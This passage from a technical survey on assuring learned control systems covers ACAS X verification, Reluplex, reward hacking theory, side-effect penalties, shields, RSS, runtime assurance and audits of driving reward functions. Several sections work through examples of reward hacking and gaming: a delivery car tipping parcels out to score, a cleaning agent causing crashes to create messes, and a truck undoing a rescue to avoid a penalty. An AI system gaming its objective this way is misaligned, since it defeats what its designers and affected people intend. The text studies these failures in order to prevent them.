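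RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard on 20 September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). Standards committees, which include regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and unions of pilots and controllers, discussed the safety and alert figures of successive designs. The current document, DO-385A, contains the logic as computer code, so every manufacturer starts from the same logic. On the three-step scale, a misspecified objective is arguably covered here, because the rules require evidence about the resulting behaviour and the industry has an agreed way of judging it. This coverage is limited to errors that show up in the agreed measures.

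### Where the advice is provably safe

A proof can cover every case its assumptions allow, including cases that millions of simulated encounters miss. The ACAS X table was too large to verify directly, because it divides the possible encounters into 29,212,664 regions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) instead derives, for each advisory, the positions and speeds from which a pilot who obeys it cannot have a near collision. The paper checks the derivation with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, then compares the resulting safe regions with the table.

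If an aircraft in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, the model requires the pilot to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. At the minimum acceleration, the aircraft reaches the required climb rate after about 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and has gained 100 feet after about 5.5 seconds. With another aircraft approaching head-on at the same height, at a combined speed of 800 knots, the proof guarantees that the advice is safe only if the two are at least about 8,000 feet apart when it is given. This calculation assumes that the pilot reacts at once, and Jeannin and colleagues went on to allow for a delay.

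Jeannin and colleagues found cases in which the table's advice conflicted with their theorem, so a pilot could obey the advice and still have a near collision. This can happen most easily with mild advice. Suppose an aircraft is level and another is 300 feet above it, descending at 1,000 feet per minute, and they will pass in 20 seconds. A pilot told "do not climb" may obey by staying level, and the other aircraft will then pass only 33 feet below. The advice is still acceptable if the system corrects it in time, here by ordering the pilot within about ten seconds to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. They therefore also identified regions in which advice is provably safe if suitable further advice follows it.

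A conflict is not always a mistake in the table, because its designers accepted some risk to avoid needless alerts. The analysis was meant partly to identify where they had done so, but a proof cannot show whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

The guarantee also depends on a model in which the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed and neither aircraft turns. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions weaken the guarantee. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops the assumption that the intruder's vertical speed is constant and treats the encounter as a game between two independent players. It proves conditions under which the pilot always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision, whatever the intruder does within its physical limits.

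### Ten properties of a neural network

A version for drones, ACAS Xu, also advises turns, and its table takes up more than two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 neural networks that together approximate the table in under three megabytes. Each network takes five measurements, such as distance and speed, and scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It has six layers of 50 units and 13,305 parameters, and, as with the small thrust network, there is no realistic way to trace those parameters to requirements.

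*Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for proving properties of these networks. Each unit passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Once we fix which of the 300 units output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can search them for an input that breaks a property. But there are 2^300 combinations to check. Reluplex extends the simplex method so that it fixes a unit only when it has to, which often avoids checking most of the combinations.

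The researchers wrote down ten desirable properties and checked each on between one and 45 networks.

| Kind of property | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warn when there is danger | no "clear of conflict" if an intruder straight ahead is closing in | both proved, on 42 networks each |
| Turn the right way | strong right if an intruder is near and approaching from the left | both proved, on one network each |
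| Stay quiet when there is no danger | "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far away | three proved, one with 4 of 45 networks undecided; two broken; one undecided |

One of the broken properties was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated option when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples on 35 of 36 networks. The solver's result doesn't show whether the network copied the table badly, the table has the same flaw, or the property is too strict, so someone has to examine each counterexample and decide.

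### What the proofs take for granted

As Fisher and colleagues said of model checking, a proof is only as good as the requirement it proves. Jeannin and colleagues prove that aircraft stay outside a zone that has a 500-foot radius and extends 100 feet above and below another aircraft. Katz and colleagues report that fewer than one in ten near collisions, defined as entering this zone, would be an actual collision, and that some researchers want a smaller zone for small drones. The zone is a stand-in for collision, and a proof that used the wrong zone would be just as valid.

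A system can also meet its requirements and still fail to prevent an accident. In January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, and Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended. They cite the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters with another version, ACAS Xr. No proof about the existing logic would have revealed the need for this change to the requirement.

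Other machines are further from proofs of this kind. ACAS X has a measurable definition of failure, but a rule such as leaving "sufficient space" does not provide one. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet turn the written standards into formal specifications that a checking tool could use. Runtime assurance has the same problem, because its monitor also needs a requirement to check against.

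### How rarely a simplified reward is safe

Designers could try to prove instead that an imperfect objective is good enough. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that most research on safe reinforcement learning still builds safety into what the system optimises, without formal guarantees, and that a hand-written reward can miss details and become hackable. Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022) defined that word in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward under policy π, and J₂(π) the total of the proxy, the reward that the designers actually wrote. The pair is hackable if, among the policies available, there are two, π and π′, for which

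$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

The proxy is unhackable if no such pair exists, so that raising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

The delivery car's two ways of ending a trip are an example. Driving to the door scores 86 on both the proxy and the true reward, since the customer gets the parcel. Tipping the parcel out round the corner scores 99 on the proxy but −1 on the true reward, because the car loses a point for the minute it takes and delivers nothing. Audits of published driving rewards check for such reversals. If the car cannot tip the parcel out and can choose only between a 14-minute and a 20-minute route, the shorter route scores higher on both rewards, so the same proxy is unhackable.

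Skalse and colleagues showed that if a set of policies includes all the small variations on some policy, as it does when policies may choose at random, two rewards form an unhackable pair only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A proxy that ignores even one thing that counts toward the true reward is therefore hackable, unless it gives every policy the same score and so is useless for training.

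The reason is geometric. A policy's expected total is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for each one times the (discounted) number of times the policy gets there:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}F_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

A policy's expected return is linear in its visit counts F, so each reward function points in one direction in the space of counts. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Taking that step requires only that the policy can vary a little in every direction.

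Suppose the true reward is 100 for a parcel delivered gently, 80 for one delivered roughly and 0 for none, while the proxy gives 100 for any delivery. If each policy always produces one of these outcomes, the proxy ties gentle with rough delivery but never reverses the true ranking. Now add a policy that delivers gently 95 per cent of the time and otherwise fails to deliver. It scores 95 on both rewards. Always delivering roughly scores 100 on the proxy and 80 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

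The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but not whether training will reach it or how much harm it would do. It also does not apply to a finite list of policies, and a table like that of ACAS X, with one fixed action for each state, belongs to such a list. But that list is far too long for anyone to check pair by pair. An assessor can use the theorem mainly as a reason to reject the argument that a proxy is safe because it agrees with the true objective in most cases.

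### Penalties for side effects

A designer who cannot list every side effect can penalise the policy for changing what remains possible. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018) proposed one such penalty in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. They compare the current state s with a baseline state b, which stands for how things would otherwise be:

$$d(s;b)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(b;x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

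R(s; x) measures how easily the system can get from s to x. It is 1 if the system is already at x, shrinks with each step needed, and is 0 if x is out of reach. S is the set of all states. After the delivery car has crossed the park, it can no longer reach any state with intact flower beds, and each of those states adds to the penalty d. The training algorithm maximises the ordinary reward minus β times d.

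Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli (2020) measured lost or gained ability instead, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They give the system a set of extra goals, which can even be random, and compare how well it could pursue each goal i after action a with how well it could after doing nothing (∅):

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\text{scale}(s)}\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

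Q_i is the total the system could still earn on goal i, and the scale makes penalties comparable across states. The penalty counts gains as well as losses so that it also discourages the system from acquiring power.

The result depends on the baseline. For example, suppose a driverless breakdown truck earns 10 points for towing a stalled car off a railway crossing before a train comes. Its one extra goal, getting the car home in working order, is worth 1 if the car is intact and 0 if it is wrecked. For every minute after the train has passed, the penalty is the plain difference between this value and its value under the baseline. If the truck leaves the car on the verge, the three usual baselines give different results.

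| Baseline | State of the car in the baseline | Penalty for leaving the car safe |
|---|---|---|
| The world when the truck set out | intact | 0 |
| The world if the truck had never acted | wrecked by the train | 1 per minute |
| The world if the truck does nothing from now on | intact | 0 |

With the middle baseline, the penalty exceeds the 10 points after ten minutes, so the truck scores higher if it collects its points and then pushes the car back onto the rails. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Comparing with the starting state avoids offsetting here, but it also penalizes changes that other people make. Comparing with doing nothing from now on avoids both problems, so both groups adopted it. Relative reachability would hardly penalize saving the car under any of the three baselines, since it counts only losses.

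The step-by-step baseline penalizes slow harm less. If the fetching robot reduces the woman's strength by one unit a day, its penalty is one unit each day, or 180 over 180 days. If the baseline is instead a world in which the robot had never fetched anything, the penalty each day is the whole loss so far, which adds up to 16,290. For a moving truck, designers must also define "doing nothing", for example as releasing the pedals or as braking to a stop, and that choice becomes part of the objective.

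### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one goal can outweigh any loss on another. Andrea Censi and colleagues (2019) proposed an alternative for self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule scores how badly a trajectory breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules in order of priority, though some rules may be unranked against each other. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, the other breaks some higher-ranking rule more badly.

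Suppose the delivery car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road and should leave 1.5 metres when it passes. It can pass now with a gap of 0.8 metres or wait five minutes for the road to widen. If the firm sets a penalty of 3 points per missing metre and 1 point per minute of delay, the penalty is 2.1 points for passing and 5 for waiting, so the car passes. A rulebook that ranks the gap above the delay makes it wait. Raising the penalty to 10 points per missing metre would also make the car wait, because passing would then incur 7 points, but the car would still pass if the wait exceeded seven minutes, and any finite penalty has a similar threshold.

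A strict ranking has the opposite fault. A car that ranks a 1.5-metre passing gap above punctuality would wait an hour behind a cyclist rather than pass at 1.49 metres. The designers can make the rule ignore small shortfalls, but they then have to choose a tolerance, and a bad one is again a misspecified objective. An assessor would still find a ranked list easier to question than a set of weights, because people can debate whether a cyclist's safety should come before punctuality, while few could say whether 3 points per metre is right.

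Holland and colleagues gave any reversal after the first an infinite penalty in ACAS X's weighted sum, which in effect ranked avoiding a second reversal above everything with a finite penalty. A near collision had a finite penalty, so that version, taken literally, would accept a near collision rather than reverse a second time. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen after one crew followed the air traffic controller instead of TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that a reversal for the other aircraft would have prevented the collision, but TCAS did not allow one in that situation. If an intruder changed course twice, a second reversal could be necessary.

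## Proofs that a system stays safe while it learns and acts

A designer who does not trust a weight can set a limit instead. Rather than subtracting 1,000 points for each collision, the delivery firm could tell the learning algorithm to earn as many points as it can while colliding on no more than one trip in a million. Some methods apply such a limit to the average over many trips, while others check every action before the machine carries it out.

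### Limits on average harm

A constrained Markov decision process has the usual states, actions, probabilities and rewards, plus a separate cost c_t at each step and a limit d on the expected total cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c_t\right]\le d$$

For the delivery car, the cost could be 1 when it hits someone, which ends the trip, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total cost is then the chance of a collision per trip. Many algorithms solve this problem with a penalty that they raise when the measured cost is above d and lower when it is below, so the firm doesn't have to guess the size of the penalty. An assessor can also judge a limit of one collision in a million trips more easily than a penalty of 1,000 points.

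The limit still permits individual accidents. With d = 0.001 and a hundred trips a day, the car may hit someone every ten days on average. An average can also hide how unevenly a policy spreads harm. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds the car spends within a metre of a cyclist, and the limit is an average of two seconds per trip. A car that spends two seconds that close on every trip meets the limit, and so does one that keeps its distance on 99 trips and then stays within a metre of a cyclist for 200 seconds on the next.

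A much lower limit is hard to check. By the formula T ≥ 3/λ, the firm would need three million trips without a collision to support a limit of one in a million, which would take it 82 years. The algorithm has the same difficulty because it has to let a policy collide to learn how often it does. Krasowski and colleagues class these methods as soft constraints, because the system can try any action during training and nobody can prove that the final policy is safe. These methods need no model of the machine or its surroundings, which makes them useful where a bad action does little damage.

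### Checking each action before it happens

Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods that rule out unsafe actions during and after training. They found 47 such works among 620 search results. All of these methods rely on a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if action a is verifiably safe in state s, and 0 otherwise.

An action is safe only if it leaves the machine with another safe action. Suppose the delivery car is queuing at a railway crossing and there is no room for it on the far side. Driving onto the rails harms nobody at first, but if a train comes, the car may have no safe action left, so the safety function must reject that move. If the function approves only actions that lead to states with another approved action, and the car starts in such a state, the car never runs out of safe actions. The function may reject some safe actions, as long as it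 never approves an unsafe one.

The methods differ in how they handle a rejected action. Suppose the car is 20 metres from a stationary bus and the learned policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². The car can brake at up to 5 m/s², and the safety function allows only braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder.

| Method | How it works | Resulting acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | swaps the unsafe action for a random safe one, or for a fixed emergency action | random between −5 and −2.5, or −5 |
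| Projection | picks the safe action closest to the one the policy chose | −2.5 |
| Masking | lets the policy choose only among safe actions | between −5 and −2.5, as the policy prefers |

#### Control barrier functions

Engineers often get a bound such as −2.5 from a control barrier function. This is a function h(s) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The rule is that h may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero:

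$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\nabla h(s)\cdot\big(m(s)+b(s)\,a\big)\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(s)$$

Here m(s) describes how the state changes by itself, b(s) describes the effect of action a, and α is a positive number that the designers choose. For a car at distance D from an obstacle, with speed v and brakes that can slow it by B, a natural choice is the distance left over after an emergency stop, h = D − v²/(2B). The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so dh/dt = −v(1 + a/B). Putting this into the inequality gives the largest acceleration the car may choose:

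$$a\;\le\; B\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right)$$

At 10 m/s with B = 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, the limit changes with distance as follows.

| Distance to the bus | Distance left after an emergency stop (h) | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

A larger α lets the car approach faster and brake later. Projection suits this kind of limit because the computer only has to find the nearest number below the limit. For a car and a bus, h is easy to write down, but Krasowski and colleagues note that finding a suitable h is hard in general, especially when the obstacles move.

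#### Shields

A shield applies the same idea to rules about sequences of events. Designers write a rule, such as "never be on the crossing unless the space beyond it is free", in temporal logic, a formal language with terms like "always" and "until". A computer then combines the rule with a model of the surroundings and works out which actions could lead to a violation. Krasowski and colleagues describe a 2018 design in which the learning system proposes several actions in order of preference. The shield carries out the first safe one, or a random safe action if none of the proposed actions is safe.

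Shields work best when a system has few possible states. A junction described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and one described by 40 has about a trillion. Another technique calculates every state a machine could reach under any wind or other disturbance. In its most general form, it becomes impractical beyond four state variables, and even a drone that moves only up, down and sideways has six.

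#### The benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding such a drone steady in disturbances. They trained five reinforcement learning algorithms ten times each. The protected systems never broke the safety limits, while the unprotected ones still did after training had converged. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the safety function intervened improved the results further.

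The simulated disturbances came from the same bounded set that the safety function allowed for, so the absence of violations confirms only that the programmers implemented the theory correctly. On a real drone, the wind may not stay within that set. Krasowski and colleagues propose comparing the simplified model with recordings of the real machine, though recordings cannot rule out stronger gusts later. Only a few of the 47 works included physical experiments.

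### Learning from camera images without unsafe actions

Most of these methods also assume that the system has the exact position of everything around it. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. Its method, VSRL, learns from images and uses a separate object detector to find the things the system must not hit.

They first write a model of how the machine and the obstacles move, and use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove which actions keep them apart. The proof yields a monitor that checks whether an action is safe. They then train the detector on artificial pictures made by pasting one image of each dangerous object onto a background. During reinforcement learning, the policy sees the whole image and picks an action. The detector converts the same image into positions, which the monitor uses to check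 the action. If the action fails, the computer picks a safe one at random. If the substitute were always the same, the unsafe action and the safe one would have identical results, and the policy would not learn to avoid the unsafe one.

For a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle, the monitor's condition is

$$2B(D-\varepsilon)\;>\;v^{2}+(a+B)\,(aT^{2}+2Tv)$$

T is the longest time between two decisions, and ε is a margin for errors in detection. The condition holds if the vehicle can accelerate at rate a for T seconds and still stop in time. With v = 10 m/s, B = 5 m/s², T = 0.5 seconds and ε = 1 metre, the car may hold its speed if the obstacle is more than 16 metres away, and accelerate at 2 m/s² if it is more than 18.35 metres away.

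Hunt and colleagues tested the method in four simple simulated environments:

- In XO, the system collects X symbols for a point each and loses a point for touching an O.
- In adaptive cruise control, it follows another vehicle at a set distance.
- In goal finding, it has to reach a target, and hitting an obstacle ends the attempt.
- In pointmesses, it earns reward for clearing up messes. Hitting an obstacle removes the obstacle and scatters new messes in its place.

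The pointmesses environment is prone to reward hacking, because a system can crash into things to create more work and then collect the reward for doing that work. The researchers compared VSRL with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm they had built it on.

| Environment | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL | Unsafe actions in training, PPO | Unsafe actions in training, VSRL |
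|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Goal finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Pointmesses | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

These are medians over at least four runs. Both systems did poorly on the last two tasks. The pointmesses result therefore shows that the monitor prevents the hack, but is little evidence of how much plain PPO would gain from it.

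The zeros depend on four assumptions. The detector must place every relevant object within ε of its true position. The system must start in a safe state and always have a safe action available. Its model of motion must include everything that can happen, and its model of its own actions must be correct. Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". That seems optimistic for a street. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the car that holds its speed 16 metres from the obstacle would hit it at about 21 km/h. A detector that misses a child also breaks the first assumption, however large the margin.

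Hunt and colleagues also proved that if a learning algorithm finds the best policy in the original environment, it finds the safe policy with the highest reward when the monitor is added. For the delivery car, that policy is still to tip the parcel out round the corner, which earns 99 points and hits nobody. The monitor would protect the flower beds only if the designers had listed them as obstacles.

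### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On a busy motorway, a car cannot always have a safe action available. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car with traffic on every side, which can do nothing if its neighbours decide to hit it. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They replaced the promise never to be in an accident with a promise never to cause one, and called the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It consists of five rules:

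1. Stay far enough behind the car in front to be able to stop.
2. Leave other cars enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on having priority if another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where other road users may be out of sight.
5. Prevent any accident that can be prevented without causing a new one.

They turned these into formulas. For the first rule, the rear car has speed v_r and the front car v_f. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a_max for the whole of its response time ρ and then brakes at only b_min. The rear car needs a gap of at least

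$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is half a second, and the rear car may accelerate at 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The rear car can brake at 0.6 g and the front car at 1 g.

| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
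| Rear car travels before it starts to brake | 12.9 m |
| Rear car brakes to a stop from 26.5 m/s | + 59.5 m |
| Front car brakes to a stop from 25 m/s | − 31.9 m |
| Safe following distance | 40.5 m |

This is a little less than the two-second gap that drivers often learn, which is 50 metres at this speed. If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking at b_min or harder within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car neither brakes harder than b_max nor drives backwards. The proof does not depend on how the planner chooses its actions, so a firm could retrain the planner without redoing the proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues contrast this with testing, where changing one line of code can invalidate billions of miles of evidence.

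Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the car-following rule with KeYmaera X. They also derived monitors that compare the cars' real motion with the model to detect when the proof no longer applies, for example because the car in front has braked harder than b_max.

A machine-checked proof can miss a danger that its assumptions exclude. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study supported by Intel, considers a rear car with much better brakes than the one in front. If both drive at 25 m/s, and the rear car can brake at 1 g but the front one at only 0.3 g, the formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car would stop well behind the front one. But the cars would collide before the stronger brakes took effect unless they started at least 1.4 metres apart. The original proof and Strauss and Mitsch's machine-checked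 proof both assume that the rear car's braking, b_min, is weaker than the front car's, b_max, so the theorem prover could not detect this problem.

The formula also needs numbers that nobody knows exactly. For example, the rear car cannot measure the brakes of the car in front. If it assumes that the other car could stop instantly, it has to leave 72 metres instead of 40.5. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes such parameters as setting a balance between safety and usefulness that depends on local culture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set them. On ice, if the rear car can brake at only 0.05 g while the front car still has grip, the safe distance is 695 metres. Koopman and colleagues list other complications, such as hills, bends, worn brakes, a boulder that stops the car in front, and slime eels spilled on the road.

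One proposal is to divide the operational design domain into many small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and prove a safe distance for each. This makes the uncertainty easier to examine, but the car may still fail to recognise which region it is in.

RSS also does not cover behavior that causes no collision. A car can drive slowly and carefully through the park, or tip out its parcels while standing still, and still follow all five rules.

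### Runtime assurance in aircraft

Aviation also pairs a complicated controller with a simple check, as traffic engineers already did with the conflict monitor. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a general form of this design, the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller normally flies the aircraft while a monitor tracks the aircraft's state. If the aircraft nears the limit of what a simple backup controller can recover from, control switches to the backup. ASTM International, an American standards organisation, published a standard practice for this design, F3269, for drones in 2017 and extended it to aircraft in general in 2021.

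Suppose a learned controller flies a drone along power lines at 12 m/s, and the drone must not leave a fixed area. The backup controller can slow it by 3 m/s², so it needs 24 metres to stop. If detecting the problem and switching take half a second, the drone covers another 6 metres, so the monitor has to trigger the switch when the boundary is 30 metres away. Engineers can prove this, and test it by flying the drone toward the boundary, without knowing anything about the learned controller.

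The design can help with approval because of how aviation assigns assurance levels. If leaving the area would be a hazardous failure, the software that prevents it needs level B, which has 69 objectives. A learned controller can't meet them, because nobody can trace its parameters to requirements. With runtime assurance, the monitor, switch and backup need level B, and a misbehaving learned controller usually only interrupts the flight. ARP4754 therefore allows a lower level for the controller, provided that the parts are independent. Here it could be level D, which doesn't require detailed low-level requirements or a measurement of which code the tests have run, neither of which a neural network can sensibly provide.

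ARP4754 also requires the less trusted part to meet at least level C where the combined failure would be catastrophic, and a level C part must have low-level requirements. Runtime assurance therefore helps drones and small aircraft more than airliners.

The monitor doesn't change when engineers retrain the controller, so they can keep much of their evidence. But they have to design the backup as carefully as the monitor. A backup that lands the drone immediately is safe over a field but dangerous over a motorway. Two monitors can also conflict. If a helicopter approaches from inside the permitted area while the drone is at the boundary, one monitor would turn the drone back into the area and the other would steer it away from the helicopter. Engineers have to decide which takes priority. RSS avoids this conflict on a single lane because each nearby car only sets an upper limit on acceleration,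 so a car that obeys the lowest limit obeys them all.

### Verifying a plan before learning starts

A monitor that checks one action at a time has trouble with harm that builds up slowly, as with the fetching robot. *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017) applies limits to a whole plan instead. Engineers first describe the task as a small, abstract Markov decision process. A probabilistic model checker, which calculates the exact probability of events in such a model, then finds abstract policies that meet the requirements. The learning system may explore only within the policy the engineers select.

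One of their test problems was an assisted-living system. Suppose such a system helps a man with dementia wash his hands in four steps. At each step it prompts him, and after a certain number of failed prompts it calls a carer. Each prompt succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and each repeated prompt has a 5 per cent chance of upsetting him. The system must call the carer in at most 20 per cent of washes and upset him in at most 4 per cent.

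| Prompts per step before calling the carer | Washes in which it calls the carer | Washes in which it upsets him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0% |
| 2 | 15% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 3% | 4.7% |

Only the plan with two prompts meets both requirements. The system can then learn which words, voice and timing work best, but it may not try a third prompt. A real task may have several acceptable plans. In *Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safety-critical Applications* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017), the model checker produces the plans that cannot improve on one requirement without doing worse on another, and an engineer and an expert in the field choose among them. *Utilising Assured Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning within Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to several systems that learn together.

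For the fetching robot, the designers could require that its user walks at least five times on 95 per cent of days. This would limit the side effect more usefully than any rule about a single cup of tea. But the proof depends on the abstract model. If the man in the example responds to only 60 per cent of prompts, the approved plan calls the carer in half of all washes instead of 15 per cent. Like the limit in a constrained decision process, these limits apply to probabilities, so the system can meet them and still upset him on a particular day.

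### Missing limits and wrong sensors

All these proofs start from measurements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that sensors make mistakes and propose detecting every object with at least two independent systems. If each system makes a dangerous error about once in 30,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Checking an error rate of λ per hour takes T ≥ 3/λ hours of recordings, so engineers can check the rate of each system with roughly 100,000 hours, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate. But low sun can blind two cameras at once, and then their errors are no longer independent. Successive errors by one camera can also be related. If a camera misses a cyclist in one picture out of 10,000, five misses in a row are almost impossible when each is a matter of chance, but likely if the cyclist is wearing something the detector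 has never seen.

A monitor also enforces only the limits that someone has written down. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes three properties that the FAA has proposed as an alternative to DO-178C. Intent means that the defined behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people want. Correctness means that the system does what the definition requires, and acceptability means that anything else it does has no unacceptable effect on safety. A proof about a monitor is strong evidence of correctness for the limits it enforces, but it does not show that those limits are complete or what the learned controller does within them. Tambon and colleagues found that the properties had not been widely adopted, partly because they lack a clear checklist. To apply them to the fetching robot, an assessor would have to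 ask what the robot could do without setting off its monitor.

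## Simulation experiments and audits of reward functions

A learned controller's behaviour within the limits set by a verified monitor depends largely on the reward function. An assessor can work out on paper which behaviour earns the most points, or train a policy in simulation and record what it does. Researchers have found serious errors in reward functions with both methods.

### Eight checks for a driving reward

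Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, audited 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten in detail and wrote to the authors for missing information. They then applied eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What the assessor asks | Result for the driving papers |
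|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Does the reward give points for a way of driving instead of a result? | 13 of 19 did |
| 2. Order of preference | Does it rank two trips as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | How many crashes would it accept? | all 9 accepted far more than people do |
| 4. Loopholes | Does the trained policy earn points by bad behaviour? | no catastrophic case; one racing car kept to the middle of the track instead of the best line |
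| 5. Missing attributes | Does it leave out something people care about? | no count; passenger comfort is an example |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Does it count the same thing twice? | no count; a collision penalty and repair costs can both include damage to the car |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designers adjust it until the policy looked good? | all 8 teams that described their process did |
| 8. Incomplete description | Can a reader reconstruct the whole problem? | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

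Designers shape rewards because a car that gets points only at the end of a trip learns slowly. They may add points for staying in the middle of the lane or subtract points for changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving oddly. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail used shaping, and none discussed such a guarantee.

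### How often a reward function accepts a crash

For the second and third checks, Knox and colleagues compared three trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the last it stays parked. People would rather have a parked car than a certain crash. If a reward function agrees, there is some probability of success p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

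$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

G is the total reward for a trip. A policy with a success rate above p scores better than a parked car, no matter how many people it hits in the remaining trips.

In 2018, Isele and colleagues published a reward function for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 point for reaching the far side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing covers about 20 metres in 4 seconds, and that a car that doesn't move runs out of time after 20 seconds.

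| Trip | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Crosses in 4 seconds | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Crashes after 2 seconds | −10 − 0.1 = −10.1 |
| Stays where it is for 20 seconds | −1 |

The equation gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. This reward function therefore favours driving over staying put as long as the car completes a little more than five successful crossings per crash, which is one crash for every 110 metres driven. To accept no more than one crash in a million crossings, the designers would have had to set the penalty at about 1.8 million points instead of 10.

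The delivery car's penalty of 1,000 points has the same problem. If staying at the depot scores 0, a successful trip 86 and a crash halfway −1,007, the firm's reward function favours sending the car out as long as it makes about 12 or more deliveries per crash.

Nine of the ten reward functions allowed this kind of comparison. Seven gave the crash a higher score than the parked car, though one of these was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues said should not be judged by real-world standards. The other two scored the parked car higher, but under the stricter one, about one crash per kilometre was still acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimated that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

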